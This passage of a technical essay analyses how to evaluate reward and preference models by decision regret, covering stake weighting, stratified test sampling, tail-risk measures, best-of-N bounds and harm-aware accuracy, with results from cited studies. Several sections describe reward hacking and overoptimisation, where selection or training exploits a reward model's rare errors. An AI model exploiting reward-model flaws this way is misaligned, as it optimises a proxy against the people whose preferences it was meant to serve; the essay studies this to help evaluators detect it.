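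Zhang and colleagues tested the method on routing and packing problems. In one, a traveller with a limited travel budget chooses which places to visit to collect the most valuable prizes. With 100 places, as in training, the weighted method collected prizes worth 33.29 on average and the unweighted one 33.26. With 500 places, which neither had trained on, the weighted method collected 74.9 and the unweighted one 35.7. On a different routing problem of that size, the unweighted method was very slightly better. The weighted method also included a term that discourages extreme confidence about any pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Zhang and colleagues could also calculate the exact value of every route, which nobody can do for human preferences.

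The nearest substitute for measuring what is at stake is to ask people how strongly they prefer one option. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each of several thousand pairs of AI responses and say whether the better one was slightly better, better or much better. They trained one reward model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and another with that loss multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the weighted model got 92.7% and the ordinary one 91.5%. Using the ratings to require a larger score gap for stronger preferences did not improve on 91.5%. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the same series, still used the weighted loss.

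RewardBench doesn't weight its cases by stake, so this result shows that strength ratings can improve ordinary accuracy but doesn't show that they lower regret. The gain was uneven, with accuracy rising from 90.5% to 93.2% on safety questions but falling from 97.9% to 96.0% on reasoning. When Wang and colleagues used the same losses to train a language model directly on the comparisons, the differences on two of their three tests were well within the margin of error.

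People rate the strength of a preference when they state it, so weighting by strength makes the weight depend on the outcome. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer response A and 30% think response B is much better. If slight preferences get a weight of 1 and strong ones a weight of 3, the trained model gives A a probability of 0.7/(0.7 + 0.9), or 0.44, although most people prefer it. The weighting makes the prediction wrong but may improve the decision, because if the ratings measure utility, B is better on average by 0.2.

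Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which people disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, so their data contain few cases in which a strong minority preference should outweigh a weak majority one. Before this filtering, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair, and then removing the doubtful pairs, raised it to 0.878. A developer who filters this way gets more reliable weights but loses the cases in which the minority preference should prevail.

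How much weighting helps also depends on whether the model can fit all the cases at once. Safe weights don't change the best model if it can, but otherwise they determine which cases it gets right. In the earlier example of a model with a single probability for sandwiches and operations, stake weights lower that probability from 0.99 to 990/5,990, or about 0.17. The model then loses 990 instead of 5,000, as little as if it were trained on regret, and the developer needs only a weight for each record.

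Weights help less when the problem is the size of the predictions. In the two-road example, weighting each record by the difference between the two travel times moves the predicted crossing point only from 0.66 to 0.71, when it should be at 1. The largest weights go to records in heavy traffic, where the driver would choose correctly even with a very inaccurate forecast. Weighting by stakes emphasizes the cases where a wrong choice would do the most harm, but only regret takes into account whether a prediction error would change the choice.

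### Getting the costly cases into the test

Weighting high-stakes choices achieves nothing if the test set contains none. If one type of high-stakes choice makes up 1% of all choices, a random test set of 200 has a 13% chance of missing it (0.99²⁰⁰). A test set of about 300 lowers this chance to 5%.

A test that includes a few high-stakes choices still has too few to estimate mean regret well. Suppose 1% of choices have a stake of 500, and a model ranks the options wrongly in 30% of these and makes no other mistakes. Its mean regret is 0.01 × 0.3 × 500 = 1.5. A random test of 1,000 choices will contain about ten high-stakes choices, and the model will get about three of them wrong. The resulting estimate has a standard error of 0.87, and about one such test in 20 would find no mistakes.

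Stratified sampling makes much better use of the same effort. The evaluator divides the choices into costly and routine ones, draws 500 from each group, and combines the results according to the groups' true shares:

mean regret = 0.99 × mean regret of routine choices + 0.01 × mean regret of costly choices.

The standard error is now 0.10. A random sample would need about 71,000 choices to be as precise. Without the reweighting, the average over the 1,000 sampled choices would be about 75 instead of 1.5.

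This precision depends on finding the costly choices in advance. If one in ten of them were mistakenly placed in the routine group, the standard error would be 0.40. Almost all of that error would come from the small chance of drawing a misplaced choice, which would count as though it represented hundreds of others.

When stakes vary from case to case instead of falling into two groups, the evaluator can use importance sampling, which draws some cases more often than they occur and gives them less weight to compensate. It is convenient to draw each case with a probability proportional to its stake. The weights then cancel the stakes, so mean regret equals the sample's error rate times the mean stake, and an ordinary accuracy test on the sample ranks models by regret. On a large sample of this kind from the thousand choices, model R would be 99.8% accurate, M 98.3% and H 16.5%.

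Importance weights can also adapt old data to new options. A language model's responses change as it trains, so the comparisons used to build its reward model become less representative of what it now produces. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current model is than the original one to produce the two responses. If both are three times as likely as before, the comparison gets a weight of 9. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, retraining the reward model with these weights led to better language models than standard training, without any new human answers. The weights reflect how often a comparison will matter but not how much, so a developer who knows the stakes could multiply each weight by them.

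### A usable protocol

The pieces fit together into a procedure that an evaluator can follow, provided that stakes are available from somewhere:

1. Describe the choices the model will face and the decision rule that will act on its predictions.
2. Give each choice a stake, or put it in a band of similar stakes, using only facts that are known before the person answers and that the model can use.
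3. Draw a fixed number of cases from each band, with most of them from the bands that hold most of the total stake, and record each band's true share.
4. Collect several independent answers for the costliest cases, where a wrong record does most damage.
5. Test every model on the same cases, and calculate mean regret and stake-weighted log loss using the true shares.
6. Report the results for each band separately as well as together, with standard errors.
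7. Repeat the ranking with other plausible stakes, and without each of the heaviest cases in turn.

The evaluator should complete the first three steps before seeing any model's results. H beats M if the stake of an operation is below 10 and loses if the stake is higher, so someone who set the stake after seeing the results could choose the winner.

Separate results for each band help developers as well as users. Loveday and colleagues recommend that evaluators add measures of calibration and similar properties to any overall score, because a single number doesn't show what needs fixing. H's results by band would show that it fails only on operations.

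### When a few cases decide the ranking

The main objection to stake weights is that a few cases can outweigh all the others. Ten of the thousand choices have 83% of the weight. A common measure of this concentration is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 14, so a weighted average over the thousand choices can be as unstable as a plain average over 14.

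Weighting also makes training harder. Ackermann and colleagues prove that a weighted reward model can fall short of the best available one by at most an amount proportional to the largest weight. When the weights are scaled to average 1, an operation in the thousand choices has a weight of 83. Such limits typically shrink with the square root of the number of records, so keeping the same guarantee as with equal weights would take about 7,000 times as much data. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the real requirement may be far smaller.

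One remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. With a cap of 50, the effective sample size rises to 85, and H still ranks behind M. But a model that is wrong only on one operation with a weight of 500 loses five times as much as M, and with the cap it appears to lose half as much. Ackermann and colleagues describe a gentler method with the same tradeoff, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square root reduces a weight of 500 to 22 and brings the effective sample size to 246, but it also makes this model look better than M.

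A cap is easier to defend when the extreme stakes are doubtful. Three-point strength ratings have a built-in cap, since "much better" counts at most three times as much as "slightly better", even if a life depends on it. If the stakes are real, using a cap means choosing to ignore part of people's losses, and the evaluator should also publish the uncapped result.

Another approach is to average regret over only the worst few per cent of cases. Financial analysts call this measure conditional value at risk, or CVaR. As the percentage shrinks, it approaches worst-case regret, and at 100% it equals mean regret:

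| Average regret over | Model R | Model H | Model M | One operation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single worst case | 1 | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| The worst 1% | 1 | 500 | 1 | 50 |
| The worst 5% | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| All cases | 0.01 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The worst case doesn't distinguish a model that is wrong on one operation from H, which is wrong on ten. Averaging the worst 1% of cases does, but it still gives R and M the same score. A tail average therefore works best alongside the mean.

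It also has the weakness of the forecaster's dilemma if the evaluator picks the worst cases by their outcomes. Suppose one treatment causes a loss of 100 in 1% of patients and no loss in the rest, while another causes a loss of 2 in everyone. The first has a lower average loss (1 against 2) but a higher loss over the worst 1% of outcomes (100 against 2). An evaluator who wants to protect the unluckiest patients may accept being guided by the second comparison. One who only wants to detect bad recommendations should rank cases by their expected loss, given what was known when the model made its recommendation.

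Reporting results over a range of stakes addresses a different concern, that the weights may be wrong. If the stake of an operation is K, the mean regret of H is K/100 and that of M is 0.1. M is better for every K above 10, so the choice between them is the same whether the true stake is 100 or 500. The model with one wrong operation has a mean regret of K/1,000 and beats M only when K is below 100, so for this comparison it is worth trying to estimate K more accurately. Flores and colleagues instead average a model's score over a bounded range of settings. This produces a single ranking but does not show where the ranking changes.

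A mistaken record is harder to deal with. Suppose the model with one wrong operation was right about it, and the patient's answer was recorded wrongly. That model then has no regret, while M, which agreed with the false record, has a mean regret of 0.6 instead of 0.1. One wrong record in a thousand has reversed the ranking. Equal weights would make the error hardly matter to the scores, but they would only hide the problem, because which model is better for these people depends on what that patient wanted. The sensible response is to check the record, and leaving out the heaviest cases one at a time shows which records need checking.

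Lerch and colleagues also argue that weighting may make it harder to detect a real difference between two forecasters. If one of them states the true probabilities, the most powerful statistical test available is based on the difference in their total log loss, and weighting that difference discards information. In Lerch and colleagues' first simulations, where only about five observations fell in the region of interest, tests based on ordinary log loss often detected the better forecaster more reliably than weighted tests did. *Weighted scoringRules* accepts that weighted scores may have less power, but notes that a difference in weighted scores is easier to interpret when particular outcomes matter.

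This is a good reason to report ordinary log loss as well. The reason is weaker for preference models, because the candidates rarely include one that gives the true probabilities. When every candidate is wrong somewhere, the one with the lowest log loss may still be wrong where errors do the most harm.

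## Whether low prediction error guarantees low regret

One can partly work out mathematically how much regret a given prediction error allows. The answer depends on whether one knows the model's largest error or only its average error, and on how common the selected options were in the test.

### The largest error

Suppose a preference model scores options on the same scale as true utility, and no score is off by more than ε. Let u(y) be the true utility of option y and r(y) its score. The decision rule selects ŷ, the option with the highest score, while y* is really the best. Adding and subtracting both scores gives

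regret = [u(y*) − r(y*)] + [r(y*) − r(ŷ)] + [r(ŷ) − u(ŷ)].

The first bracket is the amount by which the model underrates the best option, which is at most ε. The middle bracket can't be positive, because ŷ has the highest score. The last bracket is the amount by which the model overrates the selected option, again at most ε. Therefore

regret ≤ 2ε.

If a model rates every flat within half a point of its true worth on a ten-point scale, a tenant who follows it loses at most one point. The tenant can lose the full point if a flat worth 6 and a flat worth 5 both get 5.5 and the tenant takes the one worth 5.

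This bound holds for any number of options, but few evaluators can use it. A language model can produce far more responses than anyone could check, so a test measures the average error on a sample, not the largest error on any response.

### The average error and coverage

Let q be the distribution of options in the test and π the distribution of options that the decision rule selects. Write Δ(y) for the size of the model's error on option y. To get from the test to actual use, one weights each option by how much more often it comes up in use:

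average error in use = average over q of [π(y)/q(y)] × Δ(y).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. So

average error in use ≤ √C × root-mean-square error in the test,

where the coverage coefficient C is the average over q of (π(y)/q(y))². It equals 1 if options are as common in use as they were in the test. If the rule always selects one option, which had probability p in the test, C is 1/p. The error on an option that made up 1% of the test can therefore be ten times the root-mean-square error, and the error on one that made up 0.01% can be a hundred times as large.

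Regret depends on the error on the best options as well as on the selected ones. If the rule can select any option, applying the inequality to both gives

regret ≤ (√C for the best options + √C for the selected options) × root-mean-square error.

Unlike accuracy and log loss, the errors in these bounds are in units of utility. If a model puts two options in the wrong order when the stake is s, its errors on them must add up to at least s. Over the thousand choices, model H would therefore have a root-mean-square error of at least 25, while R's could be as low as 0.05. Squared error in utility would distinguish two models that tie on accuracy, log loss and Brier score, but measuring it requires knowing the utilities.

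### One bad option in a thousand

Even a small squared error in utility allows high regret if the decision rule searches enough options. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and one option, which has a probability of 0.001, has a true utility of 0. The model scores it 1, above all the others, and scores every other option correctly. The model's root-mean-square error is √0.001, or about 0.03, and it ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

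Best-of-N selection keeps the bad option whenever it draws it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999^N. If the true utilities of the other options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results are:

| N | Chance of selecting the bad option | Mean score | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
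| 1,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The score keeps rising with N, but true utility peaks around N = 31 and then falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation. The model and its test error are the same in every row.

Best-of-N makes each option at most N times as likely as before, so C for the selected options is at most N. The average error on them is then at most √N × 0.03, which is about 0.1 for N = 10 and 1 for N = 1,000. The actual average errors are 0.01 and 0.63. The bound for N = 1,000 is uninformative because errors on this scale cannot exceed 1 anyway.

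### What best-of-N can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how good a response one can select with an imperfect reward model. A language model generates responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores such responses with a root-mean-square error of ε. They measure regret against a comparator, which is another way of choosing responses, one with high true utility. The comparator's coverage coefficient, C, is large if the comparator relies on responses that the language model rarely produces.

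Their lower bound applies to every selection method, however much computing it uses. For any C of at least 16, up to the largest value the language model allows, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √C × ε.

When ε is 0.03 and C is 400, the regret is 0.15. The method uses only the scores, and several true utilities are consistent with those scores, so it can't do well under all of these utilities.

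For best-of-N they also prove an upper bound. On a 0–1 scale, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

regret ≤ C/N + √N × ε.

The term C/N reflects the risk that N draws include nothing as good as the comparator's choice. The term √N × ε reflects the risk of selecting a response that the model overrates, which grows with N. The two terms are equal when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and regret is then at most about (C × ε²)^(1/3). Reducing ε to a thousandth of its value reduces this bound only to a hundredth, but reduces the lower bound to a thousandth. A better proof would not close this gap, because Huang and colleagues show that for every N there is a problem in which C is small and best-of-N has a regret of about ε^(2/3).

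Best-of-N has a better guarantee if the comparator makes no response more than C∞ times as likely as the language model does. If N is about C∞ × ln(1/ε), regret is at most about √C∞ × ε, again leaving out constants and logarithms, so the bound shrinks almost in proportion to ε. But a single response can make C∞ very large. Suppose the comparator mostly behaves like the language model, but produces one response with probability 0.001 that the language model produces once in a million draws. Then C is about 2, while C∞ is 1,000.

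To reach the lower bound, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which doesn't always take the highest score:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Give each response a weight of (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below λ, and set λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the responses, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

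A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious. On a 0–1 scale, no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as before, however many responses the algorithm draws. In the example of the bad option, a β of 0.005 gives a λ of about 0.90 and a weight of about 20 for the bad option, so the algorithm selects it about 2% of the time. Mean true utility stays at about 0.95 even for very large N.

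When β is set to ε/√C, the algorithm's regret is at most about √C × ε, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Users rarely know ε or C, so they have to tune β, just as they have to tune N in best-of-N.

In tests, the new algorithm's advantage depended on the reward model. With the smallest reward model, taking the best of 8,192 responses to school maths problems lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single response, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%, which was within the margin of error. With the largest, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues also chose the best β but kept N fixed, which favours the new algorithm. They suspect that the differences were small because answers were either right or wrong. The best comparator then treats all correct answers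 alike, so C∞ equals C and a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal.

### Counting wins instead of utility

Most evaluators of reward models have comparisons, not utilities, so the error they can measure is pairwise error. This is the share of random pairs that the model ranks differently from true utility, where a pair tied in only one of the two rankings counts as half. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that regret can be arbitrarily large even when pairwise error is low, if utility has no upper bound.

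In this construction, the reward model gives the same top score to, say, a tenth of all responses. Most of these are worth K, but a few overrated ones, with a total probability of δ, are worth nothing, as are all responses outside the top tenth. The model misjudges a pair only if exactly one response in it is overrated, so the pairwise error is about δ. The top responses have identical scores, so a selection method can't use the scores to avoid the overrated ones. If those are the ones it picks most often, it picks one of them at least 10δ of the time, and its regret is at least 10δK.

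When δ is 0.001 and K is 500, the pairwise error is 0.1% and the regret is at least 5. When δ is 0.00001 and K is 5,000,000, the pairwise error is 0.001% and the regret is at least 500. Because regret is the product of stake and error, it can grow without limit as the pairwise error goes to zero, provided K grows fast enough.

The loss in this construction is small relative to what is at stake. A method that picks at random among the top-scored responses loses only 1% of K in the first case and 0.01% in the second. But the absolute loss still matters if the same utility scale covers many other decisions, as when a few decisions about operations are mixed with hundreds about sandwiches.

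Sriraman and Block nevertheless defend best-of-N, because they think that win rate is often a better goal than mean utility. The win rate is the probability that the selected response is better than a fresh draw from the language model. They prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall in win rate under best-of-N is at most

N × pairwise error + excess mass,

where the excess mass is the part of the comparator's probability that goes beyond N times the language model's own. It is zero if the comparator makes no response more than N times as likely. Every selection method faces some case in which it does no better than the best balance of these two terms. Best-of-N is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if N is well chosen. The result also extends to win rates against another system's responses, but the bound is looser the more that system differs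 from the language model.

Best-of-N does better on win rate because a rare error barely changes it, however bad the result. Suppose the bad option in the earlier example were worth −500 instead of 0. The win rates would not change, and the best N would still be about 31. But the mean utility of best-of-31 would be about −14, compared with about zero for a single random draw, so someone who cared about utility should not use the reward model at all.

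Win rate treats all losses as equal, much as the error rate does. Sriraman and Block reply that when people only compare responses, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists. This defence is reasonable for tasks such as creative writing but much weaker for medical advice, where one can measure the consequences of a bad response without asking people to compare responses.

Even for win rate, a large N leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top-scoring 1/M of responses, with M fixed as N grows. In the example with the bad option worth 0, setting M to 20 keeps mean true utility at about 0.96 for any large N. They also show that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than this method on win rate, so the best selection method depends on how one defines loss.

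### Heavy-tailed errors

These bounds describe the worst case. What happens in a more typical case depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Suppose an option's score is its true utility plus an independent error. If utility and error are both normally distributed around zero with the same variance, the average utility of options with a given score is half that score, so selecting for higher scores keeps helping. It may stop helping if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. An extreme score then most likely comes from a very large error on an option with ordinary utility.

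*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a rule that accepts any option that scores above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, the average utility of accepted options returns to that of a random option as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and utility has no upper limit, average utility instead grows without limit.

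They also prove that a common safeguard in training doesn't work when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the language model's outputs have moved from those of the original. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will keep it where the reward model is accurate.

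Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, and training raises the probability of scores above 1,000 to 0.01. The mean score rises by at least 10, while the divergence from the original model is only about 0.15. If training instead raises the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to 0.00001, the mean still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. The trained model can therefore have a high mean score and almost no divergence, with nearly all its outputs the same as before. This can't happen with light-tailed scores, because limiting the divergence then limits the mean score. The theorem proves only that such a model exists, and training may well not find it.

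Light-tailed errors do not guarantee low regret if they depend on utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Because only the mediocre options have any error, they get nearly all the extreme scores, and the average utility of accepted options again falls back to zero as the threshold rises.

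Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores of two open reward models. The first model's scores were approximately normal on text written by a language model, but the result on random strings was ambiguous. The second model's scores were approximately normal on random strings. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because nobody observed the errors themselves. Other researchers had found that optimising for a reward model's score eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is dependence between error and utility.

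### Checking the top of the ranking

An evaluator who can observe the true quality of a sample of responses can look for such problems directly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank each prompt's responses by score and plot Q(u), the average true utility of responses that score higher than a share u of the others. The mean utility of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

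The factor N × u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows, and at N = 64 it puts nearly half the weight on the top 1% of responses. If Q never falls as u increases, drawing more responses never lowers V. If Q rises and then falls, V either rises and then falls as N grows or moves in only one direction. V depends on the scores only through how they rank the responses, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it.

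Gui and colleagues find that when utility is bounded and errors are independent, V rises towards the highest possible utility if the errors are normal. V levels off below that if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, and eventually returns to the value of a random response if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors are normal but larger for worse responses, V can end up below the value of a random response. In one such simulation, the scores still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

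They also prove that a flaw confined to the top share δ of scores can change mean utility on a 0–1 scale by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With δ at 0.001, this gives the 1% and 63% of the earlier example. The flaw therefore has little effect on mean utility until N approaches 1/δ, so a test with a smaller N can't rule it out.

Their statistic, the tail excess, is the average true utility of the top-scored responses minus the average over all responses. A negative value means that choosing high-scored responses is worse than choosing at random. They tested it on public data for 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the four top-scored responses were correct less often than average. When one reward model chose the best of N responses on the coding task, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points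 by N = 32. With three others, accuracy was highest at N = 1, which is a single random response, and was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower at N = 32.

Gui and colleagues then used half of the prompts to calculate the tail excess and, where it was negative, to choose a cap on N. On the other half, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32 in those six combinations. But ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as the tail excess at predicting where a cap would help, scoring 0.972 against 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is within the margin of error.

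This is evidence that accuracy can reveal broad failures. The test used only 32 responses per prompt, so it could hardly find rare ones. A reward model that puts too many wrong programs in its top eighth will usually rank many random pairs wrongly. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand changes pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, so accuracy would almost certainly not reveal it.

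Evaluators can choose N without knowing the true quality of every response. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, estimate the value of best-of-N from past records with one response and one observed outcome per prompt. They draw a pool of additional responses to each prompt and rank the recorded response's score among them. If the recorded response outscores a share F of the pool, its outcome gets a weight of about N × F^(N−1). For N = 10, the weight is about 10 for a response near the top and about 0.02 for a median response. They also use the pool to predict the quality of the responses that best-of-N would select, which makes the estimate more precise.

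For each N, they then calculate the lower end of a confidence interval for the improvement over a single response, and choose the N for which this cautious estimate is highest. If it is never positive, they use a single response. The method measures how selection affects true outcomes, so it doesn't rely on the reward model being accurate. But it needs many records when N is large, since at N = 1,000 about 63% of the weight falls on the top 0.1% of responses.

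### When accuracy is enough

Low average error guarantees low regret when there are few options and the test covers them all equally. The errors for the chosen option and the best option limit regret, and with few options these errors can't be large unless the average is. With K options, regret is at most √(2K) times the root-mean-square error in utility. If that error is 0.03 on a 0–1 scale, regret is at most 0.06 for two options and 0.13 for ten. For 1,000 options the bound is 1.3, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 on this scale.

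Pairwise accuracy can also be enough to keep regret low if no single mistake loses much utility and selection is mild. Best-of-4 makes no response more than four times as likely, so a flaw in one response in a thousand affects at most 0.4% of selections. If utility ranges from 0 to 1, that lowers mean utility by at most 0.004. If a flawed response could instead cause a loss of 500, the same 0.4% could lower mean utility by 2.

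Accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to regret when a decision rule searches thousands of options, when training moves a language model towards responses that were rare in the test, or when errors are heavy-tailed. A larger test helps with rare responses. It takes about 3N random draws to be fairly sure of including a response with probability 1/N, so anyone planning to use best-of-1,000 should check the true quality of the highest-scoring responses among at least 3,000.

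## Whether accuracy predicts good decisions in tests of reward models

An accurate reward model can lead to high regret in theory, but the worst cases in the proofs may be rare in practice. Developers can check this by training the same language model separately with several reward models and seeing whether the most accurate reward model produces the best language model.

A developer uses a reward model's scores to shape a language model, and people who use the chatbot see only the language model's responses. The developer decides which reward model to use. The regret of that decision is how much better the language model would have been with the best alternative.

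Most developers still compare reward models by accuracy. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares training methods by accuracy on seven benchmarks. Its reward models write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Li and colleagues point out that, with only two possible verdicts, a model can reach the right one through an unreliable critique.

### How an error affects training

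In policy gradient training, the language model produces responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them. Responses that score above the language model's current average become more likely, and the others become less likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which of the reward model's errors matter in this process.

A language model gives each response a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case they study, the logit changes at the rate

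rate = probability of the response × (its score − average score).

Suppose the best response has a true utility of 1 and a probability of 0.05. A mediocre response has a utility of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad responses with a utility of −1 share the remaining probability. If every score is correct, the average is 0. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.40, because the language model produces the mediocre one ten times as often. The mediocre response gains probability so quickly that the best one at first becomes less likely. Once nearly every response is the mediocre one, the average score is close to 0.8 and training almost stops.

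Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1. The average falls to −0.90, the logit of the best response rises at a rate of 0.095, and that of the mediocre one falls. Training moves straight to the best response, so the error helps. It would still lower the reward model's measured accuracy whenever a test compared the mediocre response with a bad one. Shang and colleagues prove that training with correct scores can take arbitrarily longer than training with this error, if the best response is rare enough at the start.

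They also describe errors that do harm and errors that hardly matter:

- If a bad response scores higher than the best one, it can take over. This is reward hacking.
- If a bad but common response gets a middling score, training can stall on it, as it did on the mediocre one.
- A wrong score below the current average usually makes no difference, because training is already making that response less likely. The exception is when the response is really the best one.
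- A wrong score for a response that the language model almost never produces has little effect, because the rate is proportional to the response's probability.

The last claim holds only for a limited amount of training. In the simplest case, each additional unit of time, on the scale of the rates above, divides the initial probability that the proof allows by about 22,000. The claim therefore gives little reassurance to someone who plans to train for long or to use best-of-N selection, which picks out rare high scores.

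The theory also assumes a single prompt and a much simpler model than a real language model. But Shang and colleagues produced a similar stall in a real language model that had to meet two constraints in every response, such as starting with a verb. When the model already met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Giving a point only for meeting both could teach it both, but in about half of the runs it learned neither.

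### Harm-aware accuracy

These results suggest a change to the accuracy formula. Let r(A) be the score of the response that people prefer, r(B) the score of the one they reject, and V the average score of the language model's own responses to the same prompt. Ordinary accuracy requires r(B) < r(A), whereas harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

r(B) < max(r(A), V).

If A scores 0.5, B scores 1 and V is 2, the ranking is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy does not count it as an error, because training would still make B less likely. If B scores 3 instead, the ranking is an error under both ordinary and harm-aware accuracy. When a prompt has several rejected responses, B is the one with the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy, and unlike ordinary accuracy it depends on which language model the developer plans to train.

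Shang and colleagues also tried versions of both measures that give more weight to pairs of responses the language model is likely to produce, regardless of how much is at stake.

The formula can be too lenient. If A is an excellent response and the reward model scores both A and B below V, the pair counts as correct, although training would make A less likely. A reward model that scored every response in the test set below the language model's own responses would get 100%.

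### Thirteen reward models and four language models

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each. The language models had one to three billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The prompts came from the public UltraFeedback collection. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. It labelled the pairs in the accuracy test and scored ten responses to each of 500 prompts before and after training. The gain from using a reward model is the rise in ArmoRM's average score.

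Their measure of regret compares the gain from the reward model with the highest accuracy to the largest gain from any of the 13:

regret = 100 × (best gain − gain from the chosen model) / best gain.

The table gives this regret and the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain, both calculated from the published averages. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

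| | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, choosing by accuracy | 26% | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| Regret, choosing by harm-aware accuracy | 0% | 0% | 22% | 3% |
| Correlation of accuracy with gain | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Correlation of harm-aware accuracy with gain | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The same reward model had the highest ordinary accuracy in all four columns. Its gains ranked 6th, 10th, 7th and 9th out of 13, so choosing it worked about as well as choosing a mid-ranked model. The least accurate of the 13 gave the second-largest gain for Llama 3B and OLMo, and the third-largest for Llama 1B.

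Harm-aware accuracy was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama models but didn't really help for the other two. For Qwen, the two measures were almost identical. This version of Qwen had not been trained to follow instructions, and when a reward model misranked a pair, the rejected response nearly always scored above the average for Qwen's own responses, so harm-aware accuracy counted almost all the same errors as ordinary accuracy. Weighting by probability did not help consistently. Shang and colleagues note that even the best correlations stay below 0.4 and conclude that evaluating reward models reliably remains an open problem.

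The regrets in the table are less reliable than they look because each depends on the choice of a single reward model. On the 500 test pairs, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy led the runner-up by two pairs for Llama 3B, four for Llama 1B and one for OLMo. If two pairs had gone the other way for OLMo, the regret of harm-aware accuracy would have been 16% instead of 22%. The correlations are better evidence because they use all 13 reward models, though 13 is still a small number.

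The differences between language models are harder to explain away. One small reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, was right on 82.8% of the pairs, in the middle of the list. Training with it improved OLMo more than training with any other reward model did. But it lowered Llama 1B's average score by 1.945, while the best reward model raised it by 0.457. It also seriously damaged Qwen. When a GPT model compared Llama 1B's responses before and after this training, it preferred the later ones less than 1% of the time.

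A developer who chose this reward model for Llama 1B would have a regret of 526%. No accuracy figure that ignores the language model could predict this failure, since the same 82.8% goes with the best result for OLMo and the worst for Llama. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict it either. It was 85.0% for Llama 1B, higher than for four other reward models that all gave normal gains. A rank correlation also understates such a failure, because it counts a collapse only as last place.

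### Whose idea of quality

The results also depend on using ArmoRM as the truth. When Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama 1B experiment with a reward model from the Skywork family as the truth, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and gain rose from −0.1 to 0.8, and the regret of choosing by accuracy fell from 18% to 5%. Harm-aware accuracy did better, with a correlation of 0.9 and no regret.

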